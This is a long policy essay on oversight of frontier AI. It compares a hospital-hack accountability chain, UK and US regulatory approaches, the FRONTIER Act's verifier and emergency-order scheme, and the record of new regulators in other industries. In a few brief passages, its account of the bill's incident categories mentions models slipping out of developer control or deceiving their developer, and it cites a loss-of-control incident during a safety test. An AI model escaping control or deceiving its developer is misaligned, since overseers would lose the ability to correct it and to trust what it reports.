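Raji and colleagues suggest limited disclosure as a compromise. They point out that the board that oversees auditors of US companies keeps some of its criticisms private if the audit firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to cooperate, although the public doesn't learn about problems that firms fix in time.

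### One harm from warning to judgment

The earlier hospital example shows that many things have to go right. Suppose a country has disclosure rules, auditors, regulators and courts, but no dedicated AI agency.

1. In February, a tester writes a memo warning that the model is good at breaking into hospital networks. Her manager can bury it, and she may keep quiet if the law does not protect her. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.
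2. In March, the developer publishes a summary of its safety tests. If it can choose what to include, it can leave out the memo.
3. In April, an outside auditor examines the model. If the developer set the scope, the auditor may check only whether the model helps people to make biological weapons.
4. In May, the auditor finds the memo anyway and advises against release. If only the developer sees the auditor's report, it can ignore the advice and release the model.
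5. In June, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies. The hospital knows that someone attacked it, but not which model helped. The developer may have the logs, yet its duty to report them could be unclear. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, EU lawmakers wrote their definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models.
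6. In July, the health regulator questions the hospital about its security, and the data-protection regulator asks about patient records. If neither can demand the developer's test results, the investigation stops at the hospital.
7. The next year, the patient's family sues. The developer blames the criminal, and the family has to prove that the model made a difference. If the developer offers a confidential settlement, they may well take it, and no court will rule on the release.
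8. Four years after the attack, a court finds the developer negligent. The developer has replaced the model several times by then. If the damages are small compared with its revenue, it may not change how it decides on releases.

If each step independently worked 90% of the time, the whole sequence would work only about 43% of the time.

### Several overseers, or nobody in charge

The 43% figure is too pessimistic if there is more than one route to accountability. The tester could go to a newspaper, and the family's lawyers could get the memo through the court even if the auditor had never seen it. If a second route also worked 43% of the time and failed for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 68%. This is the main argument for several overlapping overseers, because a country that relies on one agency has no other way to catch what that agency misses.

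Facial recognition shows that a technically expert agency can fail to ask the right question. The US standards institute tested the software regularly for years without measuring whether it made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Outside researchers measured this in an audit called Gender Shades. Asian and African American people were later found to be up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified, as Raji and colleagues recount.

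Overlapping oversight helps less when all the overseers depend on the same information. If an auditor, a regulator and a journalist all rely on the developer's published summary, an omission from it misleads all three. A second overseer adds most when it has its own way to get information, such as a whistleblower, a legal power to demand documents, or its own tests of the model.

Several overseers can still shift blame and reach conflicting verdicts, problems that a lead agency is meant to prevent. In response, Goodman proposes strengthening the government's capacity to handle AI risks that cross sectors, but she leaves open whether existing agencies or a new body should do this work. It could include keeping registries of high-risk AI deployments, harmful incidents and audits.

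A registry would at least make neglect visible. In the hospital case, anyone with access could see that an auditor had advised against release in May and that nobody had acted. But somebody would still need a duty to respond. The legislature could give that duty to an existing regulator, but it would have to do so by law, because coordination alone does not establish who has overall responsibility.

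### The UK's reliance on existing regulators

The UK has used a version of this approach since 2023. That March, a government white paper set out five non-binding principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions and get redress. It proposed having existing regulators apply them rather than creating a new AI regulator, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*.

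The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the competition, communications, data-protection and financial regulators. Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) says the forum is important because the UK is still working out its direction on AI regulation.

The regulators have been active in their own fields. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how firms were preparing for frontier models capable of hacking, and found that AI was exposing software flaws faster than many firms could respond. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) explains that the recommendations favour checking medical devices throughout their lives over relying heavily on one assessment before sale, because AI products keep changing.

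Montgomery had this kind of sector knowledge in mind. But while a financial regulator can press a bank to fix its software faster, it has no obvious way to make a developer delay the model that finds the flaws.

Ministers have repeatedly put off a law aimed at developers. Labour originally planned a narrow bill on large language models, then postponed it in favour of a broader one, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 did not include a standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). It did include plans to legislate for regulatory sandboxes, which let businesses test products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*).

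The government's tone changed in the autumn. In September, a spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that ministers were still struggling in October to agree on how far new rules should go.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He also called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The committee puts somebody senior in charge of coordination, but developers can still refuse the request for transparency.

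### Engler's plan for American agencies

In 2023, Alex Engler proposed a more forceful version for the United States in the Brookings paper *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*. He focused on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Agencies often have authority over these decisions but lack the power to examine the software behind them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for instance, could not directly enforce discrimination law against a company that sold a biased hiring system.

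Engler would give agencies two new powers. The first is an administrative subpoena, which would let an agency demand data, code, models and documents from developers and users, and interview the people involved. The second is the power to write binding rules for a whole category of algorithm, such as résumé screeners. The agency would first have to show that the category could threaten access to healthcare, economic opportunity or essential services, that it affected enough people (perhaps 500,000 in total or a quarter of a particular group), and that it influenced a process the agency already regulated. The agency could then set standards on issues such as accuracy and discrimination, and seek penalties or compensation when companies broke them.

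He rejects a central algorithm regulator because people and software usually make these decisions together. In hiring, for example, one agency would oversee the human recruiter and another the program that ranked the applicants, and the two would constantly argue over which was responsible for what. As companies automated more decisions, work would also shift away from the agencies that understood those decisions. He would still consider a new agency for data privacy or online platforms.

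Engler acknowledges that agencies would still need more expert staff and would regulate new kinds of algorithm only after companies had started using them. He cites a review of sixteen case studies in which writing a federal rule took an average of four years. That weakens the claim that existing agencies would act faster, since most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start after 18 months. However, a new regulator might also be slow to write its rules.

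His plan also gives up much of the benefit of overlapping authority. Once an agency had authority over a category of algorithm, no other agency could duplicate that authority. This would spare companies from contradictory rules, but if that agency missed a problem, no other regulator would have the same powers to catch it.

### Late courts and models without a sector

A court judgment four years after an attack comes too late to help the patient who died, but supporters of integrated oversight reply that liability works mostly through fear of future judgments. They add that courts can also order companies to change what they do next. TLT reports that Florida is seeking restrictions on OpenAI's future model development as part of a child-safety lawsuit. Goodman would require independent evaluation of some high-risk systems before release.

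Deterrence fails for the largest harms because a company cannot lose more than it has. A developer worth $20 billion with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would create an expected harm of $10 billion, but its own expected loss would be only $200 million. On financial grounds alone, it would spend no more than that on prevention. For risks like this, a system built around courts also needs someone with the power to stop a release.

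It is also unclear which existing regulator would have that power. MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, points out that American agencies typically do not regulate the providers of general-purpose AI. At most, they reach some developers indirectly. New York City, for example, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias. This puts pressure on the companies that make the tools.

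Advocates of precision regulation see little wrong with this, because they want to regulate AI's effects on people rather than the models themselves. Their approach works well enough when the user is an employer or a bank that answers to a regulator, but not when the user is a criminal attacking a hospital. Engler's plan would not help in that case either, because the model isn't deciding who gets a job or a loan.

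Governments can fill this gap by giving new powers to existing bodies instead of creating an agency. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In the hospital case, officials with those powers could have asked for the tester's memo before the release, if they had known to look for it.

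## The case for a public regulator that licenses private verifiers

Officials with the power to inspect an AI company also need to know what to ask for, and people with that knowledge are scarce and expensive to hire. One option is for private specialists to do the inspecting, while a small public regulator decides what counts as safe and licenses the specialists it trusts to check. Supporters hope this would give oversight the force of law without requiring the government to hire hundreds of AI engineers.

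### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed making companies buy regulation from private regulators licensed by the government. The government would set the goal, and the private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting it. Hadfield and Clark thought that legislatures and public regulators lacked the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation did not hold companies to those demands.

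With self-driving cars, for example, a government could set a maximum accident rate and require every manufacturer to hire a licensed private regulator. The appeal is that officials could count crashes, without needing to understand braking software, and take away the licence of any private regulator whose clients crashed too often.

Frontier models are a harder case because they have no equivalent of a crash rate for comparing verifiers. The public regulator can't wait for catastrophes to find out which verifiers are failing, so it has to judge their methods before anything has gone wrong. That takes much of the expertise the regulator was supposed to avoid needing by licensing private verifiers.

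### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American version is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive reports from developers and license independent verification organisations (IVOs).

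The design has support from people who disagree about much else. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's auditing provisions after criticising the June draft on which the bill was based. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

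The bill applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It sorts these developers into three tiers, each with its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over the past 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public report on each new model; reports of serious incidents |
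| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

A developer has to meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A lab that had spent $15 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit and no duty to publish a framework. A company with generous investors and no product yet could easily be in this position. Anthropic's own proposal would cover such a lab. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would apply to developers of very large models with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

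The Under Secretary could raise FRONTIER's thresholds but not lower them. This seems like a mistake, because if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while the IVO assesses whether the framework, and the way the company runs its safety work, are good enough. An applicant for an IVO licence proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate before granting the licence. This arrangement is close to what Hadfield and Clark had in mind.

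The goal the government sets is much vaguer than a crash rate. Under the bill, a developer has reduced risk enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $50 billion of benefits and estimates a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes.

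Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft allowed 15 days, and that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as loss of control, even though it began during a safety test. The rival AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

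Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that such an incident shouldn't stay behind closed doors, according to a release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But her bill would keep such incidents mostly out of public view. Developers would report them to the Commerce Department in confidence. State attorneys general could ask to see the reports, but Congress would get only an anonymised yearly summary.

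### From registration to an emergency order

Suppose the developer in the hospital case has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development over the past three years, which puts it in the top tier. Its testers have warned that a new model is good at breaking into hospital networks.

The developer must first register before it may develop or operate a frontier model. It files its addresses, major owners and contact people, and pays a fee. The bill gives the Commerce Department no power to refuse a proper filing, so registration isn't a licence. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is very little for a company of this size.

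An auditor checks once a year whether the developer has followed its own framework. If the framework only requires testers to write up dangerous capabilities and a manager to read the report, the developer may well pass the audit.

The IVO is entitled to see the unredacted memo, and it isn't satisfied. On 1 January it recommends that the developer hold the model back until it has better safeguards. It must send this report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it.

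The developer has 14 days to reply, and says it will add the safeguards after release. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion, and says the response is inadequate. By 31 January the Under Secretary has the developer's response and the IVO's opinion, but can't order the developer to follow the IVO's advice. The bill provides for fines of up to $1 million a day for denying an IVO access or failing to respond to its report, but sets no fine for rejecting the report.

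In late February the IVO runs more tests. On 1 March it concludes that the model could shut down several hospitals at once without anyone directing it, and that this is an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including an attack by a model acting on its own. The IVO has 72 hours, until 4 March, to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

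The Secretary may decide not to act. Otherwise, the next step is a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent to allow this.

Suppose the Secretary serves the order on 8 March and suspends the release. The order can last for 45 days, until 22 April. The developer has until 18 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on that day, the Secretary has until 17 April to decide. That leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A developer that asked sooner could shorten the timetable, because the provisional order also ends seven days after the hearing decision.

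A final order requires written findings and lasts for 90 days. If the Secretary signs it on 20 April, it expires on 19 July, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could not challenge the provisional order in court except on constitutional grounds, but it can challenge the final order. The final order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. The fine for defying it is up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over the 90 days for a single continuing violation, and anyone who wilfully defies it could go to prison for up to ten years.

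The bill is therefore strong when a catastrophe is close but does little about a developer that is merely careless. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. By the time an IVO is confident that dozens of people could soon die, the developer may already have released the model.

The bill would also limit the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to stop another model as they stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 would have to give the company written reasons and a hearing, unless they acted for a reason other than such a risk.

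Unlike the emergency powers, private verification would start only after a delay. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing top-tier developers would have a year from the first suitable IVO licence to hire an IVO. Even if the Under Secretary licensed an IVO on the day the rules were ready, the duty might not bind anyone until about 18 months after the bill became law, which is roughly the delay in the SAFE AI draft. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the duty would never take effect.

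### Trahan's revisions and the MONITOR Act

Trahan has since tried to fill the gap between advice and an emergency order. Her November 2026 revisions would create an office in the Commerce Department, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and let it order corrections. With that power, officials in the hospital case might have been able to require better safeguards in January, when the developer rejected the IVO's advice.

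The revisions would also displace fewer state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. In its *Section-by-Section Summary*, Lori Trahan's office named frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Her new version would displace only state laws that are less protective than the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that she had published a summary of this change but no bill text.

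Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. They also report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. That could cost her Republican votes, since his office presents the single national standard as one of the bill's main benefits. But Republicans are also divided over that standard. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called the preemption in the June draft a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

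Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a competing bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. That autumn, he had said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require truly independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026). In October he also argued that voluntary promises are hard to keep because companies that put safety first risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

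MONITOR would use private verifiers, as FRONTIER would, but it adds licensing. Licensing matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under FRONTIER, a developer can release a model while it is still arguing with its IVO. If the developer needed official approval, it would have to settle the argument before release. But licensing would also make a favourable report much more valuable to the developer, which gives it a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier.

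### Designs that leave more to industry

Even under FRONTIER, each developer would write its own framework within minimum requirements, choose its own risk thresholds, and hire its own auditor and IVO.

Anthropic's draft bill is similar but gives the government less power. Baker Botts says that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. Registration usually has looser requirements than licensing. In the hospital case, the Secretary could not issue an order on 8 March but would have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model. A judge is less exposed to political pressure than the Secretary but may know less about AI.

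A FINRA-style body, such as the one Thomas proposes, would give companies a part in writing the rules, though a public supervisor could overrule the body. Developers couldn't shop around for a lenient verifier if there were only one body. But they would have a permanent seat inside it, and a weak standard would affect all of them.

Two California bills are more modest. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let developers volunteer for certification by state-approved private bodies. Certified developers would get some protection if someone sued them over harm. Because certification would be voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could avoid being examined.

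The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and allow the public to report their misconduct. This could make audits more trustworthy, but whether an audit happens would still depend on other laws or the companies themselves. The July version of FRONTIER might not displace either California bill, because it bars new obligations on developers and neither bill clearly imposes any.

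### Verifiers that need customers

The main objection to private verification is that a company will hire the verifier that is easiest on it. The problem could be especially bad for frontier AI because verifiers would have so few customers. If three IVOs shared five developers, each would have one or two clients, and losing one could eliminate half or all of an IVO's income. The July bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report, although the Commerce Department's rules could.

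The bill calls for weighing a model's expected benefits against its risks. A lenient IVO could therefore, without lying, accept the developer's optimistic estimate of the benefits and approve a model that a stricter competitor would reject.

The bill's main safeguard is the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if an IVO lost its independence, departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, used obsolete methods, or verified models whose catastrophic risks turned out to be inadequately controlled. In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find.

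The threat of revoking a licence is less convincing if there are only two or three IVOs. Officials might hesitate to revoke one because that could leave a developer with no verifier or overload the other IVOs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they have enough capacity and how independent they are.

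Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO that had assessed the model only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so an IVO that was merely careless would owe them nothing. There is a sensible reason to protect IVOs, since a small firm could never pay for a disaster on that scale and might not apply for a licence if it had to.

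Trahan's plan to have the government assign evaluators is a more direct remedy. A developer can't reward leniency with repeat business if it doesn't choose the verifier, and experiments with environmental auditors in India suggest that assignment can make audits more honest. But assignment would also remove much of the market competition from regulatory markets, because verifiers would compete for officials' approval instead of developers' business. Competing for approval would produce better methods only if officials could recognise them.

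### A regulator that depends on the firms it licenses

Officials may struggle to recognise good methods if they never test a model themselves. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could read an IVO's unredacted report and supporting material and order another assessment to check its findings. But the bill gives the Under Secretary no general right to examine the model directly. If every IVO used the same flawed test, a second assessment could easily repeat the mistake.

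The bill allows the Under Secretary to form expert panels to advise on issuing and revoking licences. The panels would help, but many of the people qualified to serve would probably work for an IVO, one of its competitors or a developer. The Commerce Department also has its own testers at CAISI. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas FRONTIER leaves that access to the private verifiers.

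Private verifiers also can't access some information. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer objects to outside testers because they lack security clearances. That would matter if, for example, an IVO needed classified information to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The Under Secretary might have that information but not the IVO's access to the model.

Employees could tell the regulator about problems that an IVO missed or played down. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident in confidence. But a warning that managers have ignored is not yet an incident, and the bill does not stop the developer from firing the employee who wrote it.

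## How new regulators have performed in other industries

The SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills differ over who should test models, but both would create a new federal regulator. Sceptics say new agencies tend to fail. Governments have created enough of them in other industries to test that claim, though the answer depends a lot on how failure is defined.

### What counts as failure

Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* describes creating an agency as a gamble for politicians. The agency may defy their wishes, or it may try to carry them out and do it badly. Either problem is hard to correct, because abolishing an agency is irreversible and replacing it is expensive.

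People who say that new agencies fail can mean at least five things, which the hospital case helps to separate. If Congress has abolished the agency, nobody reviews the model. If the agency lacks staff or powers, officials may never read the testers' memo or may be unable to act on it. If it is slow, the decision may come after the model no longer matters. If it is captured, it has grown too close to the industry and accepts the developer's assurances. If it is over-cautious, it keeps refusing the model after the developer has fixed the problem, and hospitals lose a tool that could have found security flaws in their networks.

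Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Officials who talk to developers every day will probably decide faster, but they may also start to share the developers' views. The problems are also hard to tell apart from outside. A developer that waits a year for an answer can't tell whether the agency is cautious or has too few engineers.

### How often agencies disappear

Abolition is the easiest kind of failure to count. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) lists 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 no longer existed by 1997. It gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

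This surprised political scientists, who had thought that agencies were almost never abolished. Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that only 27 of 421 had been. But he looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. His count therefore understates how often agencies are abolished, especially in their early years.

Still, 59% isn't a failure rate, because Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it lost its name, its place in government and some of its functions, even when most of its work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. Some of the 426 agencies were also meant to be temporary. The count covers many kinds of agency and gives no separate figure for safety regulators.

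The study does show that agency survival is closely tied to politics. In any given year, an agency's risk of termination was about 67% higher if the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk was roughly twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action, which is a good reason to establish an AI regulator by statute.

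Agencies were most at risk when one party created them while in full control and the other party later took full control. Those agencies were about 20% less likely to survive ten years. A regulator that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president created in 2027 could never face that situation, because neither party would have had full control at the start. Bipartisan origins might therefore protect an AI regulator better than clever legal design would.

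Counting abolitions also misses agencies that still exist in law but do little work. In February 2025, the Trump administration told staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop most of their work, although Congress had not abolished the agency. The Bureau would still have counted as surviving under Lewis's definition.

### Whether more agencies mean better government

The broadest evidence against new agencies comes from Overman and van Thiel (2016), in *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*. From the 1980s, many governments moved work from ministries to semi-autonomous agencies, promising that the public sector would perform better. Overman and van Thiel compared 20 countries and found that the change reduced both output and efficiency.

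Their result weakens the case for an AI regulator less than it seems to, because most of the agencies in question deliver services, such as collecting taxes or paying benefits. *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending* (Cingolani and Fazekas, 2019) examined whether the number of agencies in a country could explain how well its public sector did. It measured value for money by dividing a country's government performance score by the share of national income that its government spent.

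Suppose two countries both score 60, but one government spends 40% of national income and the other 50%. The first gets 1.5 points per percentage point of spending and the second gets 1.2. If some of the extra spending prevents accidents, and the score doesn't count prevention, the safer country looks less efficient.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In *The Proliferation of Autonomous Agencies*, a review of the dissertation in which Overman developed this research, Meijer (2016) pointed out that the data mostly compare countries at one point in time. Post-communist countries, which are common in the sample, may have created agencies because their ministries already worked badly. Timing also seems to matter, since in seven of the eight sectors where governments had begun using agencies before 1980, having them was associated with better public-sector performance.

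If agencies stopped coordinating with each other, every agency could improve at its own job while the government as a whole got worse. A study of whole countries can detect this decline, which a study of single agencies would miss. This is one of the main worries about adding an AI agency to the existing regulators, and the 20-country result gives it some support.

Overman's dissertation also tested whether governments compensated for losing direct ministerial control by adding audits and sanctions. Meijer reports that they did not do so systematically. An AI agency would also need somebody to hold it to account, and a bill that creates the agency doesn't automatically provide for that.

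Cingolani and Fazekas used better data and reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied public contracts in Germany, Spain and the UK from 2006 to 2016, using administrative records rather than opinion surveys. Value for money improved by 2.8% on average, or about €1.7 billion over the decade. Nearly all of the gain came from older agencies, and recent ones barely improved.

That fits the idea that an agency needs years to learn its job, which would be bad news for AI oversight. But governments may have already closed the worst of the older agencies, which could partly explain the result. Spain's 2006 law provided for ten national agencies, and some agencies closed before they started working. Getting a good price for office furniture also doesn't show that an agency can judge a frontier model.

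### Regulators with more than one job

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) is the most relevant of the comparative studies and deals specifically with regulators. After several disasters, critics blamed regulators that had a second job conflicting with safety, and Carrigan tested whether such regulators perform worse. He wrote the study as a doctoral dissertation and developed it into a 2017 book of the same name.

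He used scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. The scores he chose measure how far a programme met its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. He averaged them for each of 144 agencies, and added a survey that asked staff whether they knew how their work related to the agency's goals.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the goals |
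|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |

Mixed regulators scored about nine points lower than other agencies, and the gap hardly changed when Carrigan controlled for funding and political leanings. He had to control for politics because the office that assigned the scores was part of George W. Bush's White House and rated more conservative agencies noticeably higher.

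Mixed agencies' regulatory programmes scored about the same as their other programmes (49.0 and 48.2), which doesn't fit the usual explanation that these agencies neglect safety in favour of their other work. Having two jobs seems to make an agency worse at both. A follow-up article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), suggests that this is largely because such agencies have to take conflicting stances towards the same people, as when an office must both help a company and police it.

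Carrigan's results are reasonably good evidence for a single-purpose regulator, but they have limits. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so a few unusual ones could change their average a lot. The scores record whether agencies met goals they had set with the budget office's approval, so an agency could score well by preventing small accidents and still overlook the conditions that could cause a huge one. Carrigan also doesn't compare new agencies with old ones, so his results can't show whether being new is itself a problem.

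They also don't justify splitting every mixed agency. In his book, Carrigan argues that two jobs can have conflicting goals and still depend on the same information and people. Separating the staff makes each group's purpose clearer but makes it harder for them to help each other. He thinks this is why governments repeatedly create mixed regulators and break them up.

Both American bills would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Carrigan's figures don't show whether that is a mistake. He scored agencies within a department separately where he could, so an AI office that only regulated could count as single-purpose even inside Commerce. Japan's nuclear safety agency is a more worrying precedent. It was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and after the 2011 Fukushima meltdown critics said this had made it less willing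 to police the industry. Within five months, the government had announced plans for a new agency under the environment ministry.

### Offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service is the best-known American example of a regulator with conflicting jobs. From 1982, this Interior Department office leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the money they owed the government and regulated the safety of their drilling. Stricter safety rules could reduce drilling and therefore the government's revenue.

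In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and spilling several million barrels of oil. President Obama complained of a "scandalously close relationship" between the oil companies and their regulator. About a month after the spill began, the Interior Secretary announced that he would break up the agency. The department moved revenue collection to its own office in October 2010 and separated safety enforcement from leasing a year later, as Carrigan recounts.

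The agency had failed to prevent the disaster, but it is less clear that its structure was the reason. Carrigan studied its history in detail and concluded that public and political preferences can shape an agency's priorities as much as its internal design does. If voters and Congress want cheap oil, a separate safety bureau will face that pressure too. The break-up may also have had a drawback, because geologists who assess how much oil lies under the seabed may learn things about pressure in the rock that safety inspectors need to know, and after 2011 the two groups worked for different bureaus.

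Interior also took much longer to regulate than to reorganise. It divided the agency in about 18 months but did not issue its main new rule on controlling wells until April 2016, six years after the explosion. In 2019, under a different president, it relaxed parts of that rule.

There is no clean test of whether the new safety bureau did better than the old agency would have. Oil companies also had strong reasons to be more careful after seeing what the spill cost BP. The case is decent evidence that a regulator with conflicting jobs can fail badly, but much weaker evidence that separating those jobs fixes the problem.

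### Nuclear power after the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress had tried the same remedy with nuclear power 36 years earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and licensed them. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly alleged that its rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 assigned safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate administration.

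People still argue about whether separating nuclear regulation from promotion worked. Supporters of the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission can say that it could concentrate on safety because it had no reactors to promote. But a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, only about four years after the Commission opened, so the separation did not guarantee safety, at least not quickly.

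Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blame its caution for the roughly three decades after 1978 in which American utilities ordered no new reactors. An agency responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it has a strong incentive to refuse approval. Splitting the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, might therefore have replaced a risk of capture with a risk of excessive caution.

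This argument is plausible, and it applies to any AI agency whose only job is preventing disasters. But the Commission probably had less effect than the timing suggests. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. They cancelled many reactors before Three Mile Island, and high interest rates made the remaining ones more expensive to finance. The Atomic Energy Commission would have faced the same economy, and it was under pressure to tighten its own rules. So the new agency can't be responsible for the whole decline in orders, and nobody can know how many reactors the old one would have licensed.

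### The UK's Building Safety Regulator

The UK's Building Safety Regulator shows how a licensing system can go wrong even when almost everyone agrees it is needed. In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which created the regulator for high-rise residential buildings in England. From October 2023, developers needed its approval before starting work on such a building.

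The old system had a weakness similar to one in the FRONTIER Act. Developers could choose whether a council inspector or a private one checked their building, and private inspectors depended on developers for business. The 2022 Act removed that choice for high-rises.

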